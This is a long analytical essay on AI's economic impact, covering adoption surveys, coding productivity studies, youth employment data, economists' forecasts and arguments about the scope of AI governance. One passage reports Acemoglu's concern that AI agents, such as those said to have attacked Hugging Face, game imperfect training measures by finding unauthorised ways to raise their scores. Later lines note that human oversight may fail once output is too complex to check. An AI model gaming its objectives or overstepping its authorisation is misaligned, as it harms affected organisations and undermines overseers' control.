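The share of firms using AI, as measured by the new question, has grown modestly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have risen from 18% to about 22%. Firms had also expected slightly more growth. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and firms' plans for the first half of 2025 had turned out about right. Still, five months is too short a period to establish a slowdown.

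Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, so the firms that use it employ a disproportionate share of workers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, the 18% of firms that use AI account for 32% of employment. Workers report even wider use. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025.

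If both surveys are accurate, at least 9% of workers use AI for their jobs but don't work at firms that report using it. Some of them may work for public bodies. Baily and colleagues also note that senior managers may underestimate how much their employees use AI. An employee can draft emails with a chatbot without anyone approving a project or redesigning a process, but that limits what the firm gains.

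Surveys that rely on volunteers can give much higher figures. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2024 that 72% of firms used AI, but its respondents came mostly from large corporations.

How much people use AI varies even more than whether they use it. Baily and colleagues analysed data from early 2025 on requests to Anthropic's Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations, with 3.4% of American employment, accounted for 37% of the requests, while occupations with 88% of employment accounted for 32%. The imbalance is large enough to matter even though one company's customers may not be typical.

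Job postings measure the demand for AI skills rather than AI use. The evidence from postings that Agrawal and colleagues cite, including work by Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2021), predates ChatGPT. In more recent data from Baily and colleagues, about 4% of American postings relate to AI, broadly defined, up from at most 2% before 2017, and most of the increase came before ChatGPT. These figures are weak evidence against wide use, because people can use a chatbot without any skill that an employer would advertise for.

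By 2026, AI use was common among office workers, but most firms still did not report using it in their operations. Baily and colleagues consider wide adoption the hardest of the three criteria for generative AI to meet.

### How fast AI is improving

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI continues to improve. Its score on software engineering tests, for example, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Such scores stop registering progress as they approach 100%, and a model that passes a test may still be little use in a job where the task is less clearly defined.

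Economic improvement also requires getting more from the same resources. A model that performs twice as well at twice the cost may not raise productivity, so Baily and colleagues look at costs. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024. The price of a trillion calculations per second on a consumer graphics chip fell from $1,163 in 2007 to $20 in 2024, halving about every three years.

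A more direct test is whether newer tools help their users more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted "commits", the bundles of changes that programmers record. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer took the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own took it to 180%.

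This is good evidence that successive kinds of tool have become more useful, but researchers have found it harder to detect the effect of individual models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for jumps in output at one software company after three major model releases. An invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so output would have appeared to jump at almost any date.

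### Whether AI leads to further inventions

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but once every workplace had one, it added nothing more to growth. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because factories reorganised around it. The microscope made research more productive, so it helped produce discoveries its buyers had not planned. Economists call this kind of technology an "invention of a method of invention". Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

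Their evidence that AI resembles the dynamo consists mostly of examples, such as chat interfaces, coding assistants, robot navigation software and a tool for electricity grid operators. Many of these come from AI developers and other technology companies. There are fewer measurements of hospitals, banks or shops reorganising their own work around AI. Earlier machine learning spread first among firms such as Amazon and Google, which were digital from the start and needed to reorganise less.

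For the microscope comparison, Baily and colleagues offer three indicators:

- **Patents.** American AI patents began rising in 2018 and soon reached a level about 50% higher, which they have kept since 2019.
- **Requests to Claude.** Scientists made about seven times as many requests as their share of employment would predict.
- **Earnings calls.** From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when speaking to investors.

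These indicators show that researchers are interested in AI and use it, but not that they discover more. The patents are mainly for inventions *in* AI, and most of the rise came years before ChatGPT. Scientists use Claude for many things besides science, and the tasks most closely tied to discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. An executive who mentions AI and research in the same sentence may be trying to please investors.

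Direct evidence of faster discovery would be much more persuasive. Early drafts of the paper by Baily and colleagues cited a study that claimed AI had greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials, but they dropped it after the study author's institution and leading researchers questioned whether the study was genuine. They say credible measurements of AI's effect on scientific productivity are still needed.

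### Why gains shrink between the task and the economy

In controlled trials, AI often makes people much faster. In experiments summarised by He et al., programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% sooner. A large field study of customer support found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, mostly by helping novices. But in METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI.

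Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, attributes the difference to the effort of checking AI's output. Customer support is fairly standardised, so a bad answer is easy to spot. The programmers in METR's trial spent much of their time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, which Frey calls a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, which does arithmetic reliably, a language model can produce a convincing legal citation for a case that never existed, and checking it takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

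A study by He and colleagues examines AI adoption across a whole company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told engineers to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, sets of code changes that programmers submit for review before they become part of the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

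Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased pull requests by 46%. The increase was about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Two other methods, which compare AI adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted it, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found little sign that developers were gaming the target, since pull requests got larger and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

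AI adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically clear. Similarly, new factories gained more from electricity than old ones that still had overhead drive shafts. The newer projects also used more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the gap.

Reviewers became the bottleneck because each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The company in He and colleagues' study responded by automating much of its checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The typical human reviewer wrote about as many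 reviews with comments each month as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments.

If Frey is right, quality should have suffered. But the company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers did not open more bug fixes than expected after AI-written work. This is some evidence that firms can automate part of the verification tax, though neither measure would detect a security flaw or a tangled design that goes unnoticed for years.

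Demirer and colleagues tracked the gains all the way from writing code to releasing a finished product. The table shows how much each measure increased for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
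| Releases | 1.3 times |

They attribute this pattern to bottleneck tasks, because people still decide what to build, review the code AI writes, and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, half the value that Korinek and colleagues use. If the two have equal weight and people do no more work than before, nearly tripling AI's output would raise final output by 24%, and making it unlimited would raise final output by only 26%. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI output would double final output.

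The table may exaggerate how much of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it. A release can contain ten changes or a thousand, so a developer who adds more features to each release would produce more without releasing more often. AI also sometimes writes longer code than people need, and the first row partly reflects that. Still, the fall from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is large enough to suggest a real bottleneck.

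Customers are another limit. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has broadly increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find users. The marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI's benefits could be larger.

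Even when a firm produces more, it may not earn more. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If rival firms adopt the same tools, they may also have to pass the savings on to customers to stay competitive. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Baily and colleagues cite, more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, though many reported lower costs in particular departments.

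At the national level, Frey points out that American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder during a boom, grew by only 0.2% over the year. The gap is partly due to the different periods, since the first figure scales up a single quarter and the second covers twelve months. Neither figure suggests a surge in productivity, but the J-curve also predicts low measured productivity while firms are still reorganising.

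Gains from software alone would be hard to see in these figures. If everyone in computer and mathematical occupations produced 30% more, in line with the rise in releases, total output would be roughly 1% higher (somewhat more allowing for their above-average pay). Spread over the four years since coding assistants became widely available, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year. That would matter a lot over time, but normal variation in productivity growth could easily hide it.

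### AI in AI research

AI companies can best see how much AI contributes to their own research, but they also have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, for example, is its engineers' own estimate, and people are not always good at judging how much a tool helps them. Early coding assistants, He and colleagues note, had modest or no measurable effects even though developers liked them.

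Companies could instead report the share of their code that AI writes, which is easier to count but a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. By April 2026 AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study, yet output had at most doubled. The gap was wider with earlier tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. In the study's 2026 data release, they estimate that this raised programmers' output by only 3.6%.

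Claims about systems that do research on their own need similar care. In 2024 the developers of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, reported that it could produce publishable research papers for as little as $15 each. Baily and colleagues contrast this with an independent evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in which five of the twelve experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. The system also presented well-known ideas as new, and one experiment meant to save energy used more computing power. Research agents have improved since then, so these failures are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they show why the cost of producing a paper differs from the cost of producing a finding.

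The most useful evidence would come from an AI laboratory giving outside researchers the kind of records that He and colleagues received. Researchers could then compare the same people's work before and after they adopted new tools, and check whether more experiments led to better models. Without such records, nobody outside the laboratories can say with much confidence how much AI is speeding up its own development.

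### Whether AI is replacing workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen look for signs that AI is replacing workers, using payroll records that ADP processes for other firms. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect, then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations.

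They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

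The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. Base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, than at knowledge from experience.

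Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Several of their objections concern other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when the researchers adjust for these differences. The table covers firms in the data continuously from 2018.

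| Adjustment | Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically clear |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt them because it does the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range.

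The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had fully reversed by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards. A simple return to normal is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but other lasting changes still could.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

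The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the study may describe big firms better than the whole economy. But the survey comparison ends in 2024, so it misses the most recent widening of the payroll gap.

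There is strong evidence that young people have lost ground in exposed jobs at these firms, but only moderate evidence that AI caused it. The best reason to think AI is responsible is that the losses are greatest where AI does the task itself. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) will keep tracking the trend, so later data may show whether the gap spreads to older workers or begins to appear in whom firms dismiss.

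### Which of Garfinkel's claims the data support

These measurements mainly concern Garfinkel's claim that AI is emerging as a general purpose technology, and on balance they support it. AI is improving quickly, a large minority of workers use it, and the slow, uneven gains look much like those from electricity before factories changed their layout. Good evidence of reorganisation and invention outside the technology industry is still lacking.

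The data are much less informative about what would happen if AI replaced human labour in most domains, because nothing close to that has occurred. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and even they are mostly missing out on new jobs rather than losing existing ones. The slow gains so far are also weak evidence about how fast replacement would be. They are slow largely because people still have to review, release and choose what AI produces, and machines would do much of that work too under replacement.

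Software offers an early test of how quickly such a bottleneck can move. At He and colleagues' company, the share of code reviewed by AI rose from a fifth to more than half in about a year. Releases should start to catch up with commits if automated review proves reliable and spreads, but if hidden defects accumulate, firms will have to bring back human reviewers and the gap will remain.

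## What economists and forecasters expect

Nobody can yet measure what AI will do to the economy of 2030 or 2050, so any forecast relies partly on judgement. Experts can consider things that economic models leave out, such as how patients might react to an AI doctor. But they have mostly read the same case histories and adoption surveys as everyone else. If 200 economists expect slow change because they are all reasoning from the history of electricity, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that history.

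### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a statement on AI and the economy. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

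Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reproduces the statement, which makes three numbered points:

1. AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Many people could lose their jobs, and living standards could rise a great deal.
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

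The second point makes one claim about depth and another about speed. Korinek defended the claim about speed in a comment published with the statement, saying that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The statement itself contains no argument for either claim.

The statement is also carefully hedged with the word "could," so someone who sees a 5% chance of such a transformation and someone who sees an 80% chance could both sign it. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people think the possibility deserves preparation, not how many expect it to happen.

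The signatories don't propose a particular law, tax or programme, and they don't forecast a growth rate. *The Economist*, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The Acemoglu Wars Are All About AI*, asked who "we" are and who would decide which kinds of AI complement humans. The objection is fair, because a coding assistant might complement an experienced programmer but replace the graduate the firm would otherwise have hired.

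### Why Acemoglu signed

Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.55% over a decade, yet he signed. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* took such signatures as a sign that the sceptics had "blinked". Acemoglu said he signed because AI urgently needs redirecting to minimise its risks and benefit workers and society. He can hold that view without expecting rapid growth.

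He explained his reasoning in an essay the same month, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years. One of his examples is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which recognised speech with 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers got very little from the technology for another two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems.

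Acemoglu blames AI's small benefits partly on companies' determination to build systems that imitate people. He would rather they built tools that help workers, such as one that predicts which students will struggle and leaves the teaching to teachers. On this view, low productivity growth is a reason to act, since workers could lose their jobs to machines that add little to output. David Autor, who has written with him on the subject, said at an event covered by Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026) that they were advocating a different direction, not a slowdown.

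His forecasts for jobs are harder to reconcile. In October he told CBS that unemployment could triple within ten years if nobody acts, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*. If unemployment started at 4%, it would reach 12%. But if AI replaced 5% of all work and none of the displaced workers found other work, unemployment would reach only about 9%. He may also be counting jobs lost when AI does part of the work, or he may have become more pessimistic.

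### The poll of 94 economists

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported more optimistic views from a poll of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, Búsqueda's licensed Spanish version of the article, 54% expected AI to significantly raise output and productivity in many or almost all G20 countries over the next decade. Most also thought AI would not cause a large or lasting rise in unemployment, though the article gives no percentage.

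Many respondents thought clerical, customer service and entry-level jobs were vulnerable to AI but expected new jobs to replace them. About a third warned that African countries could fall behind because of weak infrastructure. Others worried about the Philippines, which depends on call centres and outsourced office work.

These answers conflict less with "We Must Act Now" than the headlines suggest, because the poll was mostly about what economists think will happen and the statement is about what could happen. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, whom the *Financial Times* quoted in its article on the poll, shows how the two can be compatible. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he said AI was probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but that bottlenecks would keep growth well below Silicon Valley's predictions. For example,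 AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials.

Economists agree much less about the total number of jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 of them, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. A London School of Economics review of 74 studies, quoted by Watson, found estimates of AI's effect on employment ranging from −20% to +25%.

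### Forecasts with numbers

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics.

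The respondents first forecast the American economy given whatever they believed about AI. They then repeated the forecasts for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
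- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

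The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% a year in 2021–2025, and participation was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, all things considered | Participation, rapid scenario |
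|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

An ageing population explains part of the fall in participation. To isolate the part due to AI, Karger and colleagues compare the economists' rapid scenario with their slow one, in which participation falls to 59.2%. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 11 million of about 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. The true figure could be quite different, since the two scenarios might also differ in other ways.

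The growth forecasts are strikingly low given that the rapid scenario comes close to Garfinkel's condition, at least in what AI can do. In the growth models, machines that could replace nearly all workers might raise growth to 15% a year or more. The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario is 3.5%, below the American average of about 4% for 1951 to 1973. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for 2050, they found only about a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%, even in that scenario.

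Economists most often explained this caution by the slow diffusion of new technology, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population and trade wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also reports that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

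The analogy with electricity only partly supports such a low figure. If AI could do most tasks by 2030, firms would have had nearly twenty years to adopt it by the late 2040s. A 40-year delay, like that between the first power stations and the productivity surge of the 1920s, would explain the forecast, but a 20-year delay, like that between the first use of unit drive and the surge, would not. None of the earlier technologies could do most human work, so their delays may not apply to AI.

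Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement about AI's economic effects, such as Acemoglu's with Davidson, is about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite about their respondents, whose long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

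This conclusion is less secure for 2050 than it looks, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who both assume the rapid scenario may expect very different progress over the following twenty years, and the analysis would count their disagreement about technology as disagreement about economics.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Many of the best-known economists alive signed "We Must Act Now," but it gives no numerical forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts in a survey, but their respondents were mostly less prominent. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the "well-known" group. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference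 to the main results. They could not correct for the possibility that people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI already held unusual views about it.

Many participants in these exercises have ties to the industry. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and The Next Web lists the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. AI companies gain when investors believe their product will transform the economy, though a public warning may also bring regulation they do not want. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led when he defined transformative AI, funded the survey. The *Financial Times* poll included economists from asset managers and consultancies, whose clients may have money in AI. People without such ties, including many academics, also signed the statement, so industry interests are unlikely to explain it fully.

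Wording also affects the answers. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69% of chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected "meaningful" productivity gains from AI within twelve months. An economist who considers 0.1% meaningful would give the same answer as one who has 2% in mind. When the Kent Clark Center polled economists, John Vickers of Oxford explained that he took "increase" to mean an increase compared with a world without AI. Someone comparing the future with today might answer differently despite expecting the same future.

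Much of the research on jobs relies on the term "exposed to AI", which has several meanings. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Measures of what AI could do in theory gave higher figures than measures of what workers use it for. The five measures differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whom people often describe as especially at risk.

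Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution about predictions of mass unemployment. World Commerce Review's *The impact of artificial intelligence on growth and employment* cites the economist Alan Manning's observation that the direst predictions about automation in the 2010s had not come true. But those predictions were about machines that could do much less. Superforecasters have no record on questions like these either, since they earned their reputation by predicting events within a few years, not the economy 25 years ahead.

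Expert opinion may also be out of date by the time it is published. The survey closed in February 2026. In April, Chivers (2026) noted in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that economists who had long doubted AI's effect on jobs were beginning to take the possibility of disruption seriously. Garicano said that nobody could still doubt AI's importance after the previous six or eight weeks. Respondents to a repeat survey might therefore assign a higher probability to the rapid scenario, though what economists expect to happen in it would not necessarily change.

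### Agreement on urgency without agreement on size

People can agree that preparation is urgent while disagreeing about how likely a large change is. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of losses if AI progress is rapid, but would achieve nothing otherwise. It is worth the money if the probability of rapid progress is above 5%. An economist who puts that probability at 14% and an enthusiast who puts it at 60% should both support the programme. If it cost $60 billion, the threshold would be 30%, and only the enthusiast should support it.

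Until people know how large the change will be, wide agreement is therefore possible only on preparations that are cheap and unrestrictive, such as collecting better data. "We Must Act Now" avoids this difficulty by not specifying what action the signatories want. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, describes it as one contribution to an unsettled debate about the pace, scale and consequences of change.

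Economists also disagree about what kind of action to take. In October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI, and Joshua Gans, who wrote with Agrawal and Goldfarb on general purpose technologies, answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and answers. Both economists regard AI as important, and their first disagreement was not about growth rates.

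Acemoglu asked whether the danger came from superintelligence or from "distorted intelligence". He had in mind AI agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He suspects that developers train agents to score well on measures that cannot fully capture what people want, so the agents find unauthorised ways to raise their scores. Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as keeping AI within safe domains and treating it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool.

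Gans replied that an AI system could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long worried about. He objected mainly to the restrictions, which he thinks would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few organisations. He also thinks that most people would never have used AI under such rules. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies already do with human flaws.

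Gans's comparison with people also supports Acemoglu's position. Societies punish many kinds of harm afterwards, but they license surgeons and pilots before letting them work because some mistakes cannot be undone. Gans's approach is reasonable for a homework chatbot, whose errors are small and easy to correct, but much riskier for agents that can break into other organisations' computers, because the damage may spread before anyone notices.

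Gans and Acemoglu disagree less about who holds power over AI. Gans accepts that the people who train a model build their own preferences into it, and that users may not notice. In his second question, Acemoglu argued that if AI is even half as important as its developers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction, and that leaving the decision to experts could be dangerous. His argument depends on AI being important, but it would apply however quickly the change came.

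## From the size of the change to the scope and urgency of governance

Acemoglu's claim that an important technology calls for democratic control is one version of a common inference, which runs from how much AI will change production to how much governance it needs. The inference usually rests on four premises:

- AI enters most kinds of production.
- Its effects cross sectors and national borders.
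- Institutions adapt slowly.
- Early choices about the technology persist.

People conclude that the rules for AI should be broad, demanding, international and introduced soon. Their premises are all plausible, but each supports only part of that conclusion, and only with a further step that people often leave out.

| Premise | What it supports | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| AI enters most production | Wider scope | AI causes harms that each industry's existing rules miss |
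| Effects cross sectors and borders | Wider scope, higher level | No existing institution covers both those who cause the harm and those who suffer it |
| Institutions adapt slowly | Earlier action | The harm would arrive before institutions caught up |
| Early choices persist | Earlier action | Someone can recognise a bad choice while it is still easy to change |

Stringency hardly appears in the table. How strict a rule should be depends on how severe, likely and reversible the potential harm is, and economic growth measures none of these. AI could double every accountant's output without doing much damage, while a model with a few hundred users might help one user build a weapon.

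The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a separate case for strictness. He wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to the worst outcomes because of "algorithmic black swans", extreme harms from AI that are hard to predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as a car insurer does with millions of accidents, or calculate it, as a poker player does. They also think a democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

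Their objection is a good reason not to base a severe restriction on one person's estimate. But governments still need estimates, because deciding against a restriction also means judging that the catastrophe is unlikely enough to accept.

### Wide use and the choice of instrument

Nearly every office uses spreadsheets, but no country has a regulator for them. Spreadsheet mistakes can be very expensive, but the law on accounting, contracts and fraud already deals with the results. Electricity is just as widespread, but governments regulate both its supply and the appliances that run on it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) uses the example of electricity to argue that states may need to regulate AI models directly, not only their applications.

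Unlike spreadsheets, electricity has some dangers that arise in the supply. A surge can damage anything plugged in, so it makes sense to prevent it at the source, while a badly designed toaster can be handled by rules for toasters. AI has both kinds of problem. A security flaw in a model that thousands of products rely on is like the surge, and a hiring tool that discriminates against women is more like the toaster. We can't tell which kind is more serious from the share of the economy that uses AI.

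It doesn't determine which instrument to use either. Hadfield argues that because AI is so general, the models themselves should be overseen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same generality. It argues that no single body could adequately regulate so many uses, and that governments should prefer soft law and limit any new rules to specific harms.

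*Governing Hyperobjects* draws a third conclusion, that AI calls for decentralised governance through tools such as smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. It argues that AI, like global warming, is a "hyperobject", something so vast and dispersed that regulators cannot see it whole. But the difficulty of regulating AI is not evidence that smart contracts would work better. The article also accepts that regulators can target any particular AI system. This is a large concession, because regulators would usually need to control particular systems.

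### Dafoe on scope and institutional fit

Dafoe wants AI governance to have a scope "commensurate to the challenges". He is describing a field of research and policy work, so his argument is mainly about how much people should study and prepare for, and it doesn't imply a law that covers everything AI touches.

His reason is that similar problems arise in different settings. Legislatures have long struggled to control generals, and shareholders to control managers who know more than they do. Engineers trying to control AI agents may be able to learn from people who understand those failures, but a field that considered only software would leave those people out.

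He also recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on today's problems that will also help with more extreme ones later. For example, a government could set up a team to investigate accidents involving AI customer-service agents. The team would learn how to obtain a company's records and reconstruct what an agent did, skills it would need if a much more capable agent caused a disaster. This work is worthwhile whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

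Some useful work does not scale in this way. A statistical test for bias in loan decisions is little help in judging whether a model could attack a power grid. Oversight that relies on people checking an AI system's output may also fail once the output is too complex for them to check.

To decide which institution should act, Dafoe starts with externalities, the side effects of one party's actions on others. He then asks whether an institution has the right reach, representation, skills and power to manage them. He applies this approach to self-driving cars. The table lists his six tests and adds a harder case for comparison.

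| Does the institution have the needed... | Traffic safety agency, self-driving cars | National regulator, a model that helps criminals hack computers |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical reach? | Mostly, since the cars are on its roads | Often not, since developer, attacker and victim may be in different countries |
| Authority over the issue? | Yes for crashes, less clearly for privacy and hacking | Probably shared between several agencies |
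| Legitimate representation of those affected? | Largely | Not of victims abroad |
| Technical competence? | It needs new skills, such as testing in simulators | Much of the knowledge is inside AI companies |
| Institutional competence? | Yes, from regulating ordinary cars | Little experience |
| Influence? | It can keep unsafe cars off the road | It can restrict domestic sales but not foreign attackers |

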